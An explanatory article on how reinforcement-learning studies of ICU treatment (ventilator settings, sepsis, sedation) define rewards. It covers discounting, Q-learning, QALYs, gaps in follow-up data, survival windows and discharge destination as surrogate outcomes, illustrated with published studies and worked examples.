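# Surrogate rewards in clinical reinforcement learning: ICU length of stay in place of quality-adjusted life years

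## How a treatment policy is learned from intensive-care records

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose lungs, heart, kidneys or other organs have failed or may soon fail. Machines and drug infusions take over part of the work of those organs, monitors record the patient's condition around the clock, and doctors and nurses adjust the treatment in response. Each adjustment changes the patient's condition and so affects the next decision. Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for such sequences of decisions, and researchers have applied it to ICU records to work out which doses or machine settings lead to good outcomes. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 17 of them from the last three years of that period. Part of the appeal is that, by their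 account, only 9% of treatment recommendations in the ICU rest on randomised trials, so doctors have little other evidence to guide them.

The method needs a number for how well each patient did. Ideally that number would reflect how long and how well the patient lived afterwards, but ICU records rarely contain this, so researchers score something the records do contain. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (from here on, the Amsterdam ventilation study), Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) used 1,118 ICU admissions of ventilated Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands to train models that recommend two ventilator settings. They wanted to improve quality of life, which is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by health). They say openly that they used length of stay in the ICU as a surrogate because they had too little data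 from after discharge.

### One patient, hour by hour

About a third of critically ill patients spend time on a mechanical ventilator. Staff control two of its settings in every mode: FiO2, the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes (21% in ordinary air), and PEEP, the pressure that remains in the lungs at the end of each breath out. Too little oxygen starves the organs, and too much is toxic to the lungs. Too little pressure lets parts of the lung collapse, while too much reduces the flow of blood back to the heart and can make carbon dioxide build up. There is no consensus on the best values, as Roggeveen and colleagues point out, so fitting them to the individual patient may be worthwhile. They left the other ventilator settings out of the recommendations to keep the model simple and reduce the data and computing power it needs.

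An imaginary woman with Covid-19 pneumonia is on a ventilator, and the staff review its settings every hour. At nine o'clock her FiO2 is 50% and her PEEP is 8. Her *state* is all the data the computer has about her at that moment, including the settings, blood gases, blood pressure, drugs and laboratory results. In the Amsterdam ventilation study, a state has 158 such features, and the last known value replaces any missing measurement. The *action* is what the staff do next. In this example, they raise PEEP to 12 and leave the oxygen unchanged. At ten o'clock she is in a new state, partly because of that action, and the staff decide again. Her *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards until she leaves the ICU or dies there. The average stay in the Dutch data lasted 12.8 days, or about 300 hourly decisions.

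A *policy* is a rule that maps a patient's current state to a recommended treatment. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, except that a policy can use far more detail about the individual patient.

*Rewards* are numbers that score care as good or bad. An *intermediate reward* comes at each time step, usually for a change in a vital sign or laboratory value. For example, it might be slightly positive if a patient's blood carries more oxygen at ten o'clock than at nine with the same oxygen supply. A *terminal reward* comes once, at the last step, and depends on how the stay ended. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the terminal reward is +1 for a patient who survives and −1 for one who dies within 90 days.

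The *return* adds these rewards up. For a stay of $T$ hours, numbered from 0, the return from hour $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1-t}\, r_{T-1}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at hour $t$ and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. Small departures from 1 matter a good deal over a long stay. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, set γ at 0.99 for hourly drug doses. At that value a terminal reward one day away counts for 79% of its face value, and one 300 hours away for about 5%.

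A discount factor γ below 1 favours shorter stays among survivors, even if the reward doesn't include length of stay, because a +1 for survival is worth more the sooner it comes. A −1 for death weighs less the later it comes. Murphy (2024), in the technical overview *Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the choice of γ to the designer, "just like the design of the reward function".

### How the ending reaches the earlier decisions

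The Dutch models use Q-learning, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$. This value is the expected return if a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ now and the best available treatment at every later step. If the estimates are good, the policy only has to pick the action with the highest $Q$ in the patient's current state.

The estimates start out arbitrary. For each recorded hour, the algorithm then computes a target equal to that hour's reward plus γ times the highest Q in the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. The last hour of a stay has no next state, so its target is the terminal reward alone.

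Suppose γ is 0.9, the only reward is a +1 at the end, and the woman leaves the ICU alive at noon after decisions at nine, ten and eleven. The estimate for the eleven o'clock decision moves towards 1. The ten o'clock decision led to the state at eleven, which now has a value near 1, so the estimate for ten o'clock moves towards 0.9, and the one for nine o'clock towards 0.81. Repeated passes through the data spread the final reward back, an hour at a time, to the day of admission. Murphy uses a similar toy case, a short row of positions with a reward of 1 at one end, to show the effect of γ. At γ = 0 only the position next to the goal has any value. At γ = 1 a step away from the goal can have the same value as a step towards it, because the goal can still be reached later. At γ = 0.9 the shortest path has the highest value.

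The target uses the *highest* Q in the next state, whatever the doctors did there, so the method can learn from imperfect care. If other patients in a state like hers at ten o'clock did better on lower pressure, the nine o'clock estimate uses the value learned from them. The resulting policy can therefore combine good decisions from many stays. Because hardly any two patients match on all 158 features, a neural network estimates Q and applies what it learned in one state to similar ones.

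All of this works poorly when the only reward comes at the end. Whether the woman survives or dies, some 300 decisions share the credit or blame, regardless of which helped and which harmed her. Specialists call this the credit assignment problem. Only comparing many similar patients can separate the good decisions from the harmful ones, but the 70% of the Dutch admissions used for training provide fewer than 800 outcomes.

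Some studies therefore use intermediate rewards, which arrive during treatment and let the algorithm compare settings before the stay ends. Roggeveen and colleagues reward changes in two measures of gas exchange: the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen supplied, and the share of each breath that reaches no working lung tissue. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *medDreamer* (2025) bases the reward on hourly changes in an organ-failure score and in blood lactate.

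Intermediate rewards can also change which policy scores best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing program that earns points for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In *IntelliLung*, a European project on ventilator settings, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) give up to 1 point per time step for keeping blood gases, heart rate and blood pressure within safe ranges. With that reward alone, a long time on the ventilator would similarly score higher than a short one, so they also subtract a full point at every step.

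A more general safeguard is to give every state a health value Φ and set the intermediate reward to γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over a whole stay, the values of the states between the first and last cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. If the final state's value is zero, the remaining term depends only on the state in which the patient arrived. No policy can influence that state, so the best policy is the same as with the terminal reward alone. But Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) note in *medR* that this guarantee assumes the original reward already describes the right behaviour. If the terminal reward favours the wrong policy, intermediate rewards of this kind will only help the algorithm find that policy faster.

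Researchers must then weigh the two parts against each other, with no accepted way to do it. According to Xu and colleagues, the terminal reward is often so large that the rest has little effect, and the choice of weights is mostly ad hoc. Roggeveen and colleagues trained models under six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

### Learning and testing without touching a patient

Reinforcement learning programs can learn by trial and error, but experimenting on patients this way would be dangerous, so ICU studies use *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy only from past records. Each recorded hour becomes a row with four entries (state, action, reward, next state), and the algorithm learns from a fixed table of these rows. Because the table has evidence only about treatments that clinicians gave, offline methods keep the policy close to those treatments. Yousuf and colleagues count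 26,880 possible combinations of their six ventilator settings but let the policy choose only among the 1,870 that occur in their data. Romero-Hernández and Camara penalise doses in proportion to their squared distance from what the clinicians prescribed. One version of the policies in the Amsterdam ventilation study can change PEEP or FiO2 by only one band at a time while the patient is on the ventilator.

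The finished policy must also be tested on old records, for the same reason. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates what return a policy would have earned had the staff followed it, commonly by reweighting the records. Stretches where the doctors happened to do what the policy recommends count for more, and stretches where they did something else count for less or nothing. If doctors raise PEEP in a fifth of cases like the woman's at nine o'clock, and the policy would always raise it, her nine o'clock step gets a weight of 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, so that it also represents the patients whose doctors left PEEP alone. This requires knowing how often doctors choose each action in each state, which Roggeveen and colleagues estimate from the most similar recorded states. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* compares its policy with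 the physicians' own, a random choice among 18 actions, and the most common action for everybody. Each estimated return is in the units of whatever reward the researchers defined.

### The score is a choice

The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is calculated only from the rewards the researchers defined, so the patient's good counts only to the extent that those rewards reflect it.

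Researchers have used different rewards. Liu and colleagues describe a study of blood-sugar targets that assigned +100 to patients alive 90 days after admission and −100 to those who had died, and a study of drug combinations that assigned +15 for survival to hospital discharge and −15 for death before it. The size of the reward does not matter if it is the only one, because multiplying every return by the same factor does not change the ranking of policies. The date when survival is measured does matter, because a patient who goes home after three weeks and dies in the sixth week would receive −100 in the first study but +15 in the second.

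Researchers disagree about whether rewards should count deaths after discharge. Xu and colleagues count only deaths in the ICU in the standard rewards they compare with their own, because they think a policy should be judged only on what it can control. They argue that penalising a death 60 days after discharge might lead the algorithm to learn that stabilising and discharging that patient was a mistake. Romero-Hernández and Camara count deaths up to 30 days after discharge, because a policy trained without them could favour treatments that look good during the stay but do harm later.

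They also tested the effect of the choice of reward directly, by training two policies for sedatives and painkillers on the records of 47,144 ICU stays. The first policy's reward penalised only reported pain, while the second's also penalised death, with ten times the weight. For patients with many other illnesses, the first policy shifted towards more opioids and less propofol (a sedative), and the second shifted the opposite way. In the stays held back for testing, patients died somewhat more often when their doctors had dosed more like the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119), and less often when their doctors had dosed more like the second policy (−0.316).

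The mortality figures deserve caution because sicker patients may receive different drugs, and a correlation cannot separate the effects of the drugs from those of the illness. The authors call the findings preliminary and observational. The finding that the recommended doses changed with the reward is much firmer, since it does not depend on what caused the deaths. Closer agreement with either policy went along with less reported pain, so a researcher who checked only pain, the outcome in the first reward, would have seen nothing wrong with the policy learned from that reward.

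## What a QALY measures and why ICU records do not contain it

A quality-adjusted life year is one year of life multiplied by a *utility weight*, a value for the person's state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. One year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and so do two years at a weight of 0.5. If a patient's health passes through several states after the ICU, the total is

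$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i u_i\, t_i$$

where $u_i$ is the utility weight of state $i$ and $t_i$ is the number of years the patient spends in it. Health economists use this total to compare treatments that prolong life with treatments that improve it. Roggeveen and colleagues lacked the data from after discharge to calculate it.

### Where the weights come from

Intensive-care researchers often get weights from the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire with one question each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For each question, the patient picks a level from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems). The answers form one of 3,125 possible five-digit codes, such as 11111 for someone with no problems.

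A national *value set* assigns a weight to each code. To build one, researchers usually interview members of the public and ask how they would trade length of life against health. Someone who considers ten years in a described state as good as seven years in full health gives that state a weight of 0.7. The researchers then fit a statistical model to the answers to estimate weights for the codes that no interview covered.

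Value sets differ widely between countries. *Changes in quality of life 1 year after intensive care* (Porter, Simons and colleagues, 2024) used the Dutch set, which runs from −0.446 to 1, with negative values for states the Dutch public judged worse than death. *Psychometric evaluation of EQ-5D-5L in OHCA survivors from the TTM2 trial*, a study of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital, used Swedish weights, which run only from 0.243 to 0.976. One reason for the difference is that Swedish respondents valued their own current health, while Dutch respondents valued imagined states. The same five answers can therefore be worth more QALYs in Sweden than in the Netherlands.

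Health economists also discount future QALYs, so a healthy year soon counts for more than a healthy year later. At a typical rate of 3.5% a year, they divide the QALYs of each later year by another factor of 1.035. The discount factor γ in reinforcement learning does the same thing on a very different time scale. A rate of 3.5% a year corresponds to an hourly γ of about 0.999996, whereas the hourly γ of 0.99 that Romero-Hernández and Camara chose for sedation makes a reward a year away worth almost nothing. A QALY reward would therefore have to come as a lump sum at the last step of the stay, with the yearly discounting already applied.

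### Two patients

Two hypothetical patients, A and B, both lived at home before they fell ill. Patient A leaves the ICU on day 10, goes home and lives for eight years at a utility weight of 0.75. Patient B leaves on day 2 for a nursing home and lives for two years at 0.35.

$$\text{A: } 8 \times 0.75 = 6.0 \text{ QALYs} \qquad \text{B: } 2 \times 0.35 = 0.7 \text{ QALYs}$$

Discounting at 3.5% a year, with the first year at full value, lowers A's total to 5.3 and hardly changes B's. A's total is much higher with or without discounting, although B had the shorter stay.

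Even a lump-sum reward at discharge is still discounted by γ. With an hourly γ of 0.99, A's 6.0 QALYs arrive about 240 hours after admission and are worth 0.54 when discounted to admission. B's 0.7 arrive after about 48 hours and are worth 0.43. The ratio between the two rewards falls from more than 8 to about 1.2, so researchers with perfect QALY data would still need a γ very close to 1.

The lifespans and weights are illustrative, but the weights are within the range that ICU survivors report. Porter and colleagues compared EQ-5D-5L scores before and one year after intensive care in 3,913 Dutch survivors. One year after an unplanned admission, the median was 0.81 and the middle half of patients scored between 0.67 and 0.89, a range that includes patient A's weight. After a planned admission the median was 0.85, the same as for the general Dutch population aged 40 and over. The medians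 for the 22 diagnosis groups ranged from 0.64 for obstructive lung disease to 0.89 for coronary bypass surgery. Patient B's weight of 0.35 is lower than the scores of at least three quarters of the survivors in every group, since the lowest 25th percentile was 0.36, after neurosurgery. On the Swedish scale, 0.35 would be close to the worst possible health.

A researcher cannot look up a patient's quality-of-life weight from the diagnosis. In each of the 22 groups, some survivors improved by at least 0.08, the smallest change that earlier studies found to matter to patients, and others declined by at least as much. Giving every patient the group's median would remove the differences that might reveal a better treatment.

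### What the databases follow up

To reward a policy with QALYs, a researcher needs each patient's date of death, questionnaires repeated between discharge and death, and a way to link both to the hourly ICU record. Health before admission also matters. Earlier studies cited by Porter and colleagues found it to be the most important predictor of long-term outcomes after intensive care. If the state leaves it out, the algorithm may attribute a patient's existing good health to the ventilator settings.

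Four databases show how much of this is available. MIMIC-IV contains records from a hospital in Boston, and its documentation explains how staff matched patients to the Massachusetts register of deaths. eICU pools records from many American hospitals and keeps outcomes in its *patient* table. *AmsterdamUMCdb* (Elbers, 2026) presents a new edition of the Amsterdam database, with 78,000 admissions between 2003 and 2023. *The Dutch Data Warehouse, a multicenter and full-admission electronic health records database* (Fleuren, Dam and colleagues, 2021) describes the fourth database, which was built from the records of Covid-19 patients in 25 hospitals and supplied the records for the Amsterdam ventilation study.

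| Database | Deaths known up to | Quality of life after discharge | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | One year after hospital discharge | No questionnaire | No later deaths |
| eICU | Hospital discharge | No questionnaire, but discharge location | Uncertain order of hospital stays within a year |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | One year after discharge, in the first release (2020) | No questionnaire | Anonymous records, which outsiders cannot link to later data |
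| Dutch Data Warehouse | Hospital discharge | No questionnaire | No hospital deaths from five hospitals |

Patients A and B would have the same survival record in MIMIC-IV, because both are alive after one year and the database contains no later deaths. In the older MIMIC-III, whether B's death after two years could appear would depend on the bedside computer system. According to MIMIC's description of that version, it includes deaths up to four years later for patients recorded in one system, but only up to 90 days later for patients recorded in the other. eICU would record neither death, but it would show that A went home and B went to a nursing home.

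The Dutch Data Warehouse has gaps even before patients leave hospital. Among 2,900 patients with a recorded outcome, 707 died in the ICU and 853 died in the ICU or later in hospital. At least 146 people therefore left the ICU alive but died before leaving hospital. The true number may be higher, because five hospitals kept their ICU and ward records in separate systems and could not supply the later deaths. Hospitals also transferred 367 patients elsewhere, sometimes to places whose records the researchers did not have, and 196 patients were still in the ICU when the hospitals extracted the data.

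Researchers do not always use the data they have on deaths after ICU discharge. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, notes that survivors face readmission and a shorter life expectancy, and suggests that a policy may have to account for their expected lifetime. But his method maximises the chance of surviving the ICU stay, and he excluded patients who died in hospital after leaving the ICU.

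Some of the missing information exists outside these databases. In the Netherlands, *Long-term mortality of Dutch COVID-19 patients admitted to the intensive care medicine* obtained dates of death after discharge by linking the national ICU registry to health-insurance claims. *Getting valuable and valid insight in life after ICU* used the same claims and also matched the registry to the patients in the study by Porter and colleagues, through a random identifier that both datasets contain. For those patients, survival and quality of life can be examined together. But the registry's clinical data come from the first 24 hours after admission, so it lacks the trajectories needed to learn hourly decisions. The Dutch Data Warehouse has trajectories but no follow-up, and a QALY reward needs both for the same patients.

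Privacy rules make it harder to link ICU records to quality-of-life questionnaires afterwards. Fleuren and colleagues collected records without asking for consent, arguing that doctors could not reasonably seek it from so many severely ill patients during a pandemic, but they let patients opt out. Questionnaire answers can't be collected that way, because someone has to contact each patient and get a reply. In Amsterdam, auditors judged the shared database to be anonymous under European law, which lets the hospital offer it to researchers worldwide. Those researchers cannot trace patients to add questionnaire answers, so the hospital would have to link the answers before removing patients' identities. Elbers names recordings of monitor signals and free text as possible future additions to the database, but not questionnaires.

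### Why follow-up studies do not simply fill the gap

Several recent studies have collected EQ-5D answers from ICU survivors. The most obvious difficulty in joining their data to the hourly records is that many patients drop out. Porter and colleagues started with 12,888 eligible patients in eleven hospitals. Of these, 7,735 took part and 5,534 answered the first questionnaire. A year later, 5,198 of that group were alive, and 3,913 had completed both questionnaires. That is 75.3% of the survivors who had answered at the start, but only 30% of eligible patients.

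Response rates elsewhere vary widely. In *Psychometric evaluation of EQ-5D-5L in OHCA survivors from the TTM2 trial*, 817 of 939 survivors (87%) answered the questionnaire six months after cardiac arrest. *Effects of a brief primary care intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms*, a trial among 319 ICU survivors, followed up 84.9% of them at six months and 77.4% at twelve. These patients had already agreed to join a trial, so response rates may be lower among ICU survivors in general. *Health‐Related Quality of Life One Year After Intensive Care Unit Admission*, whose patients most resemble those in the Amsterdam ventilation study, invited 182 Covid-19 survivors after a year, and 105 (58%) answered.

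In the Dutch study, the people who gave no answers were younger, had more chronic illnesses and had reported worse health before admission than those who answered. Porter and colleagues conclude that they may have overestimated the survivors' quality of life.

For reinforcement learning this is worse than a general overestimate, because treatment can affect who answers, and a treatment that leaves more patients unable to respond can appear better as a result. Suppose that 100 patients survive after one treatment, 80 with a weight of 0.8 and 20 with a weight of 0.2, and that those 20 are too impaired to fill in the form. The reported average is 0.8, but the true average is 0.68. After a second treatment, all 100 patients survive with a weight of 0.75 and answer. Training a policy on the reported averages would favor the first treatment, although it leaves a fifth of its survivors too impaired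 to answer.

Relatives can answer on a patient's behalf, and in the Dutch study they completed up to 35% of the first questionnaires, depending on the diagnosis. The share was highest for neurological conditions and injuries, where patients are often unable to respond. Porter and colleagues cite studies that found relatives' answers reliable, but the cardiac-arrest study excluded 32 such answers. The protocol for a Danish follow-up, *Electronic Patient‐Reported Health‐Related Quality of Life Trajectories in ICU Survivors*, excludes people who have no suitable mobile device or whom the interviewers judge unable to answer the online form themselves. Excluding patients who cannot answer makes sense in a study of what patients themselves report, but it would remove many of the worst outcomes from a reward.

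Answers about health before admission can understate a patient's usual health, because patients who arrive unexpectedly are asked to recall the day before they went to hospital, when many were already ill. Covid-19 survivors had the largest average improvement of any group, 0.18, and Porter and colleagues suggest this may be because their illness had begun before the day they were asked to recall. If so, a reward based on the change in health would credit intensive care with their recovery from the infection.

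The cohorts are also small for this purpose. Porter and colleagues had complete answers from 440 Covid-19 patients, fewer than half the number of admissions in the Amsterdam ventilation study, and even that study had few outcomes to learn from.

A patient's QALY total is final only at death, so researchers would not know patient A's until eight years after she went home. Porter and colleagues' cohort follows patients for up to five years, so researchers using it would have to forecast the rest of A's life. A single questionnaire takes less effort, but it records only one moment. Someone who scores 0.75 after a year may have spent most of that year at 0.4, or may decline soon afterwards.

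During those years the total also depends on whether survivors return to hospital, develop new illnesses, and receive good or bad care outside the ICU. *Dutch ICU survivors have more consultations with general practitioners* than comparable members of the public, both before and after their stay, so heavy use of care afterwards may have little to do with what happened in the ICU. Xu and colleagues' objection to counting deaths 60 days after discharge applies more strongly to a period of eight years.

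If we assume that better ventilator settings add 0.1 QALY on average, and that total QALYs vary between patients with a standard deviation of 3, even a randomised trial would need about 14,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study using old records would need more patients, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill the patient is. This helps explain why researchers look for an outcome closer to the treatment decision.

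### Objections to the QALY itself

Even with complete data, people would dispute whether QALYs are the right goal. The best-known objection is that they put people with disabilities at a disadvantage. Ten extra years count as 10 QALYs for someone in full health but 6 for someone with a permanent disability and a weight of 0.6. A health service that gives priority to whoever gains the most QALYs would choose the person in full health. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because people who already live with a disability would also have a weaker claim to treatment. A 2010 US law forbids Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what to cover.

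Defenders of QALYs answer that the weight is a value placed on a state of health, not on the person in it. If a year with a disability counted as 1, preventing the disability would add nothing to the total. Some analysts therefore report a second total that counts every added year of life the same for everyone and applies the weights only to improvements in health.

Age raises a similar problem, since a 30-year-old usually has more years to gain than an 80-year-old. The economist Alan Williams defended some preference for the young, arguing that older people have already had their "fair innings". Critics regard that preference as age discrimination.

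Both objections are much weaker when a policy only chooses among treatments for the same patient. An 80-year-old has fewer QALYs to gain than a 30-year-old, but the algorithm compares only her own prospects under different ventilator settings. The objections apply again when a policy decides who gets a scarce bed or who must leave to make room. They may also apply, less strongly, during training, because errors about patients with many years ahead are larger in QALYs, and a network trained to reduce its total error will fit those patients more closely.

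QALY weights average over people's values, which is a more serious objection to using them for bedside decisions. Suppose 60% of patients survive one treatment, for five years at a weight of 0.9, and 80% survive another, for five years at 0.6. The first yields 2.7 expected QALYs and the second 2.4, so a policy that maximizes expected QALYs recommends the first. But a patient who would put the more impaired state at 0.8 gets 3.2 from the second and has good reason to want it.

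People often come to value impaired health more highly once they live with it. Porter and colleagues suggest that this adaptation may explain why many survivors have lasting physical, mental or cognitive symptoms but relatively few report a lower quality of life. Some health economists conclude that QALY weights should come from people living in the health state, as in Sweden. Others think the public should set them, at least where it pays for the care. The argument for public weights is about dividing a shared budget, and it gives a doctor little reason to override one patient's wishes. Ideally the weights would be the patient's own, but a sedated patient on a ventilator can't supply them.

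Negative weights cause trouble in an automated reward. On the Dutch scale, two years at −0.2 come to −0.4 QALYs, while an immediate death scores 0, so a policy could raise its return by letting some patients die. Researchers can prevent this by treating every negative weight as 0, but they then overrule the people whose answers produced the scale. The questionnaire also has no question about memory or concentration, although cognitive problems are common after intensive care.

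A reward without utility weights is still not neutral. A terminal reward of +1 for every survivor gives patients A and B the same score, which treats two years in a nursing home at a utility of 0.35 as equal in value to eight years at home at 0.75.

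## How death, discharge destination and length of stay are turned into a score

The simplest terminal reward adds a fixed number of points if the patient survives and subtracts the same number if the patient dies. Xu and colleagues trace one common choice, plus and minus 100, to the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommended fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Roggeveen and colleagues describe VentAI, a 2021 system for ventilator settings, as designed to minimise deaths within 90 days.

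Later studies kept the idea but changed the number of points or how long a patient must survive. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave 25 points for surviving the ICU stay. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, a language model that tries out sepsis treatments on a simulated patient before it recommends one. Its training gave 15 points for survival. EZ-Vent, the system in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, gives *a* points for survival to hospital discharge and subtracts half as many for death. The researchers tuned *a* during training.

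| System or study | Treatment | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (2018) | Sepsis | +100 for survival, −100 for death |
| VentAI (2021) | Ventilator settings | Aimed at the fewest deaths within 90 days |
| Wang and colleagues (2022) | Sepsis | +25 for surviving the ICU stay, −25 for death |
| EZ-Vent (2024) | Ventilator settings | +*a* for survival to hospital discharge, −*a*/2 for death |
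| Roggeveen and colleagues (2024) | Ventilator settings | Graded points for time of death, time in the ICU and discharge destination |
| *medDreamer* (2025) | Sepsis, ventilator settings | Equal plus and minus, for 90-day survival in sepsis and hospital survival on a ventilator |
| Standard reward tested by Xu and colleagues (2026) | Sepsis, ventilator settings, dialysis | +100 for leaving the ICU alive, −100 for death there |
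| Wu and colleagues (2026) | Sepsis | +15 for survival, −15 for death, in a simulator that predicts 90-day mortality |
| *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) | Ventilator settings | +1 for survival, −1 for death within 90 days |
| Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) | Sedatives and painkillers | Penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge |

### What the number of points changes

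EZ-Vent's halved penalty looks lenient, but on its own it changes nothing. If a policy gives patients a chance $p$ of survival, their expected terminal reward is

$$p\,a - (1-p)\,\frac{a}{2} = 1.5\,a\,p - 0.5\,a$$

which rises with $p$ just as it would with equal values. Without discounting or other rewards, both versions rank all policies in the same order. The gap between survival and death starts to matter once something else earns or costs points.

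Wu and colleagues also subtract 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so before any further adjustment, a violation raises the expected score only if it increases the patient's chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points. They then divide the total by 10 and limit the result to between −2 and 2. Ignoring intermediate rewards, a violation lowers a survivor's score from 1.5 to 0.5, but lowers the score of a patient who dies only from −1.5 to −2, because the limit replaces −2.5 with −2. The penalty is therefore half as large when the patient dies. They probably didn't intend this, since the stated purpose of the limit is to keep training stable.

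Xu and colleagues compared the plain ±100 reward with versions that add intermediate rewards. They argue that the plain reward is too noisy to learn from, because survival depends on how ill the patient is as well as on the quality of care. Among sepsis patients who survived, the policy trained on the plain reward chose the same treatment as the clinicians in 25.4% of time steps, against 27.5% with intermediate rewards. For ventilation, the figures were 19.8% and 21.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Agreement with clinicians is also a weak measure of quality, because a policy that improved on their care would sometimes have to disagree with them.

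Many of these studies use only part of the stay and attach the patient's later survival or death to the last step of that extract. Wang and colleagues use the first 24 hours after the onset of sepsis, in two-hour steps. EZ-Vent's records stop after 48 hours of ventilation at most, and the sepsis records in *medDreamer* run from 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after it. In *medDreamer*, a death on day 80 therefore counts against decisions made over three days, more than two months earlier. An advantage is that the extracts have similar lengths however long the patient stays, so a discount factor below 1 no longer favours early discharge. It still does in the Amsterdam ventilation study, which uses the whole ICU admission.

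### How long a patient must survive to count

Using two-hour or four-hour steps is a technical choice, but whether to count deaths only in the ICU or also for months afterwards depends on what one thinks intensive care is for. Counting only ICU deaths leaves out many later deaths. Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, examined 82,480 ICU admissions in MIMIC-IV. The patient died in the ICU in 7.38% of them, and left the ICU alive but died within the 90-day follow-up in a further 12.7%.

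A reward that counts only ICU deaths would give full points for the 92.6% of patients who left alive, although about one in seven of them died within the 90 days. More than 60% of deaths would therefore have no effect on what the algorithm learns. Simha and colleagues also found that 18.9% of discharged patients returned within 90 days, and 12.24% within a day. If researchers score each admission separately, a patient who leaves, returns the next day and then dies counts as one success and one failure.

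With a short window, the reward can also improve when a treatment moves deaths from the ICU to the ward without preventing any. Suppose that 7 of 100 patients die in the ICU and 13 die later, within 90 days. If a new policy changes these numbers to 4 and 16, a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death improves by 600 points per 100 patients when it is based on ICU deaths, but stays the same when it is based on 90-day deaths. One of the discharge rules that Simha and colleagues simulated had a similar effect, with fewer ICU deaths and more later deaths.

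Xu and colleagues object that penalising late deaths may make a policy too cautious about discharging patients. This applies most to a policy that decides who leaves the ICU, which may learn to associate discharge with later deaths and keep patients in. But a 90-day window that starts at admission counts a death on day 70 wherever it happens, so keeping the patient in would improve the score only if it prevented the death. Discounting complicates this, because a penalty at the end of a longer stay weighs less. The objection is weaker for a policy that chooses ventilator settings, since it doesn't decide on discharge.

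Xu and colleagues also object that a late outcome brings in hindsight, whereas a reward should depend only on what was known when the decision was made. Taken strictly, this would also rule out ICU deaths, which nobody knows about in advance either. They accept this and leave death out of their own reward. The objection therefore applies to outcome rewards in general and gives no reason to prefer a short window to a long one.

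A better argument for the short window is that it needs less data. Suppose a change in ventilator settings prevents two ICU deaths per 100 patients and has no effect on later deaths. With the death rates in MIMIC-IV, a randomised trial that counted only ICU deaths would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counted all deaths within 90 days would need about 6,100, because the later deaths add variation unrelated to the ventilator settings. The same problem arises when learning from old records, which is harder than running a trial.

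A long window adds noise and therefore requires more data, while a short one can reward a change that helps nobody. With tens of thousands of admissions, the long window seems worth the extra noise. This is much less clear with the 1,118 admissions in the Amsterdam ventilation study, where the researchers had no choice because their database follows patients only to hospital discharge.

The choice of outcome often depends on the database in other studies too. *medDreamer* uses death within 90 days for its sepsis records, which come from MIMIC-IV, but death in hospital for its ventilator records, which come from eICU. Wang and colleagues had 90-day deaths in their data but scored survival of the ICU stay, explaining that they wanted to improve the patient's condition during the first 24 hours.

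Hospital mortality is an awkward compromise because it counts deaths only until discharge, and the time to discharge varies. A hospital that sends frail patients to nursing homes after two weeks will record fewer deaths than one that keeps them for six, even if the same number die overall. Training on records from many hospitals mixes these differences in discharge practice with the effects of treatment.

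### What discharge destination adds

Where a patient goes after hospital is a rough sign of independence. Patients who can wash, dress, eat and move about safely usually go home, while others may need a nursing home or a rehabilitation centre. Hospitals record the destination for administrative reasons, so researchers get it without questionnaires or follow-up. Unlike survival to any of these dates, the destination distinguishes patient A, who went home, from patient B, who went to a nursing home.

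But discharge destination depends on much besides health. It depends on where the patient lived before, since a nursing-home resident who recovers completely will normally go back to the nursing home. Two people with the same disability may go to different places because one has a partner who can help at night and the other lives alone. In some countries, insurance determines who can afford rehabilitation. When places are short, patients may go home when they would be better off elsewhere, or stay in hospital until a bed becomes free.

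Patients who leave hospital for a hospice, or go home to die, are alive at discharge. If the database doesn't record later deaths, both groups count as survivors, and those who went home have the highest-ranked destination.

These influences may well be connected with treatment, in which case they would do more than add noise. Suppose one hospital has a rehabilitation centre next door and its doctors happen to favour high ventilator pressure. Its patients will go to rehabilitation more often than those elsewhere, and the algorithm may attribute this to the pressure unless the state contains enough information to account for the hospital.

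"Home" also covers very different outcomes, from a patient who is back at work to one who needs a carer four times a day. Discharge to rehabilitation is just as ambiguous, because many patients go home after a few weeks there.

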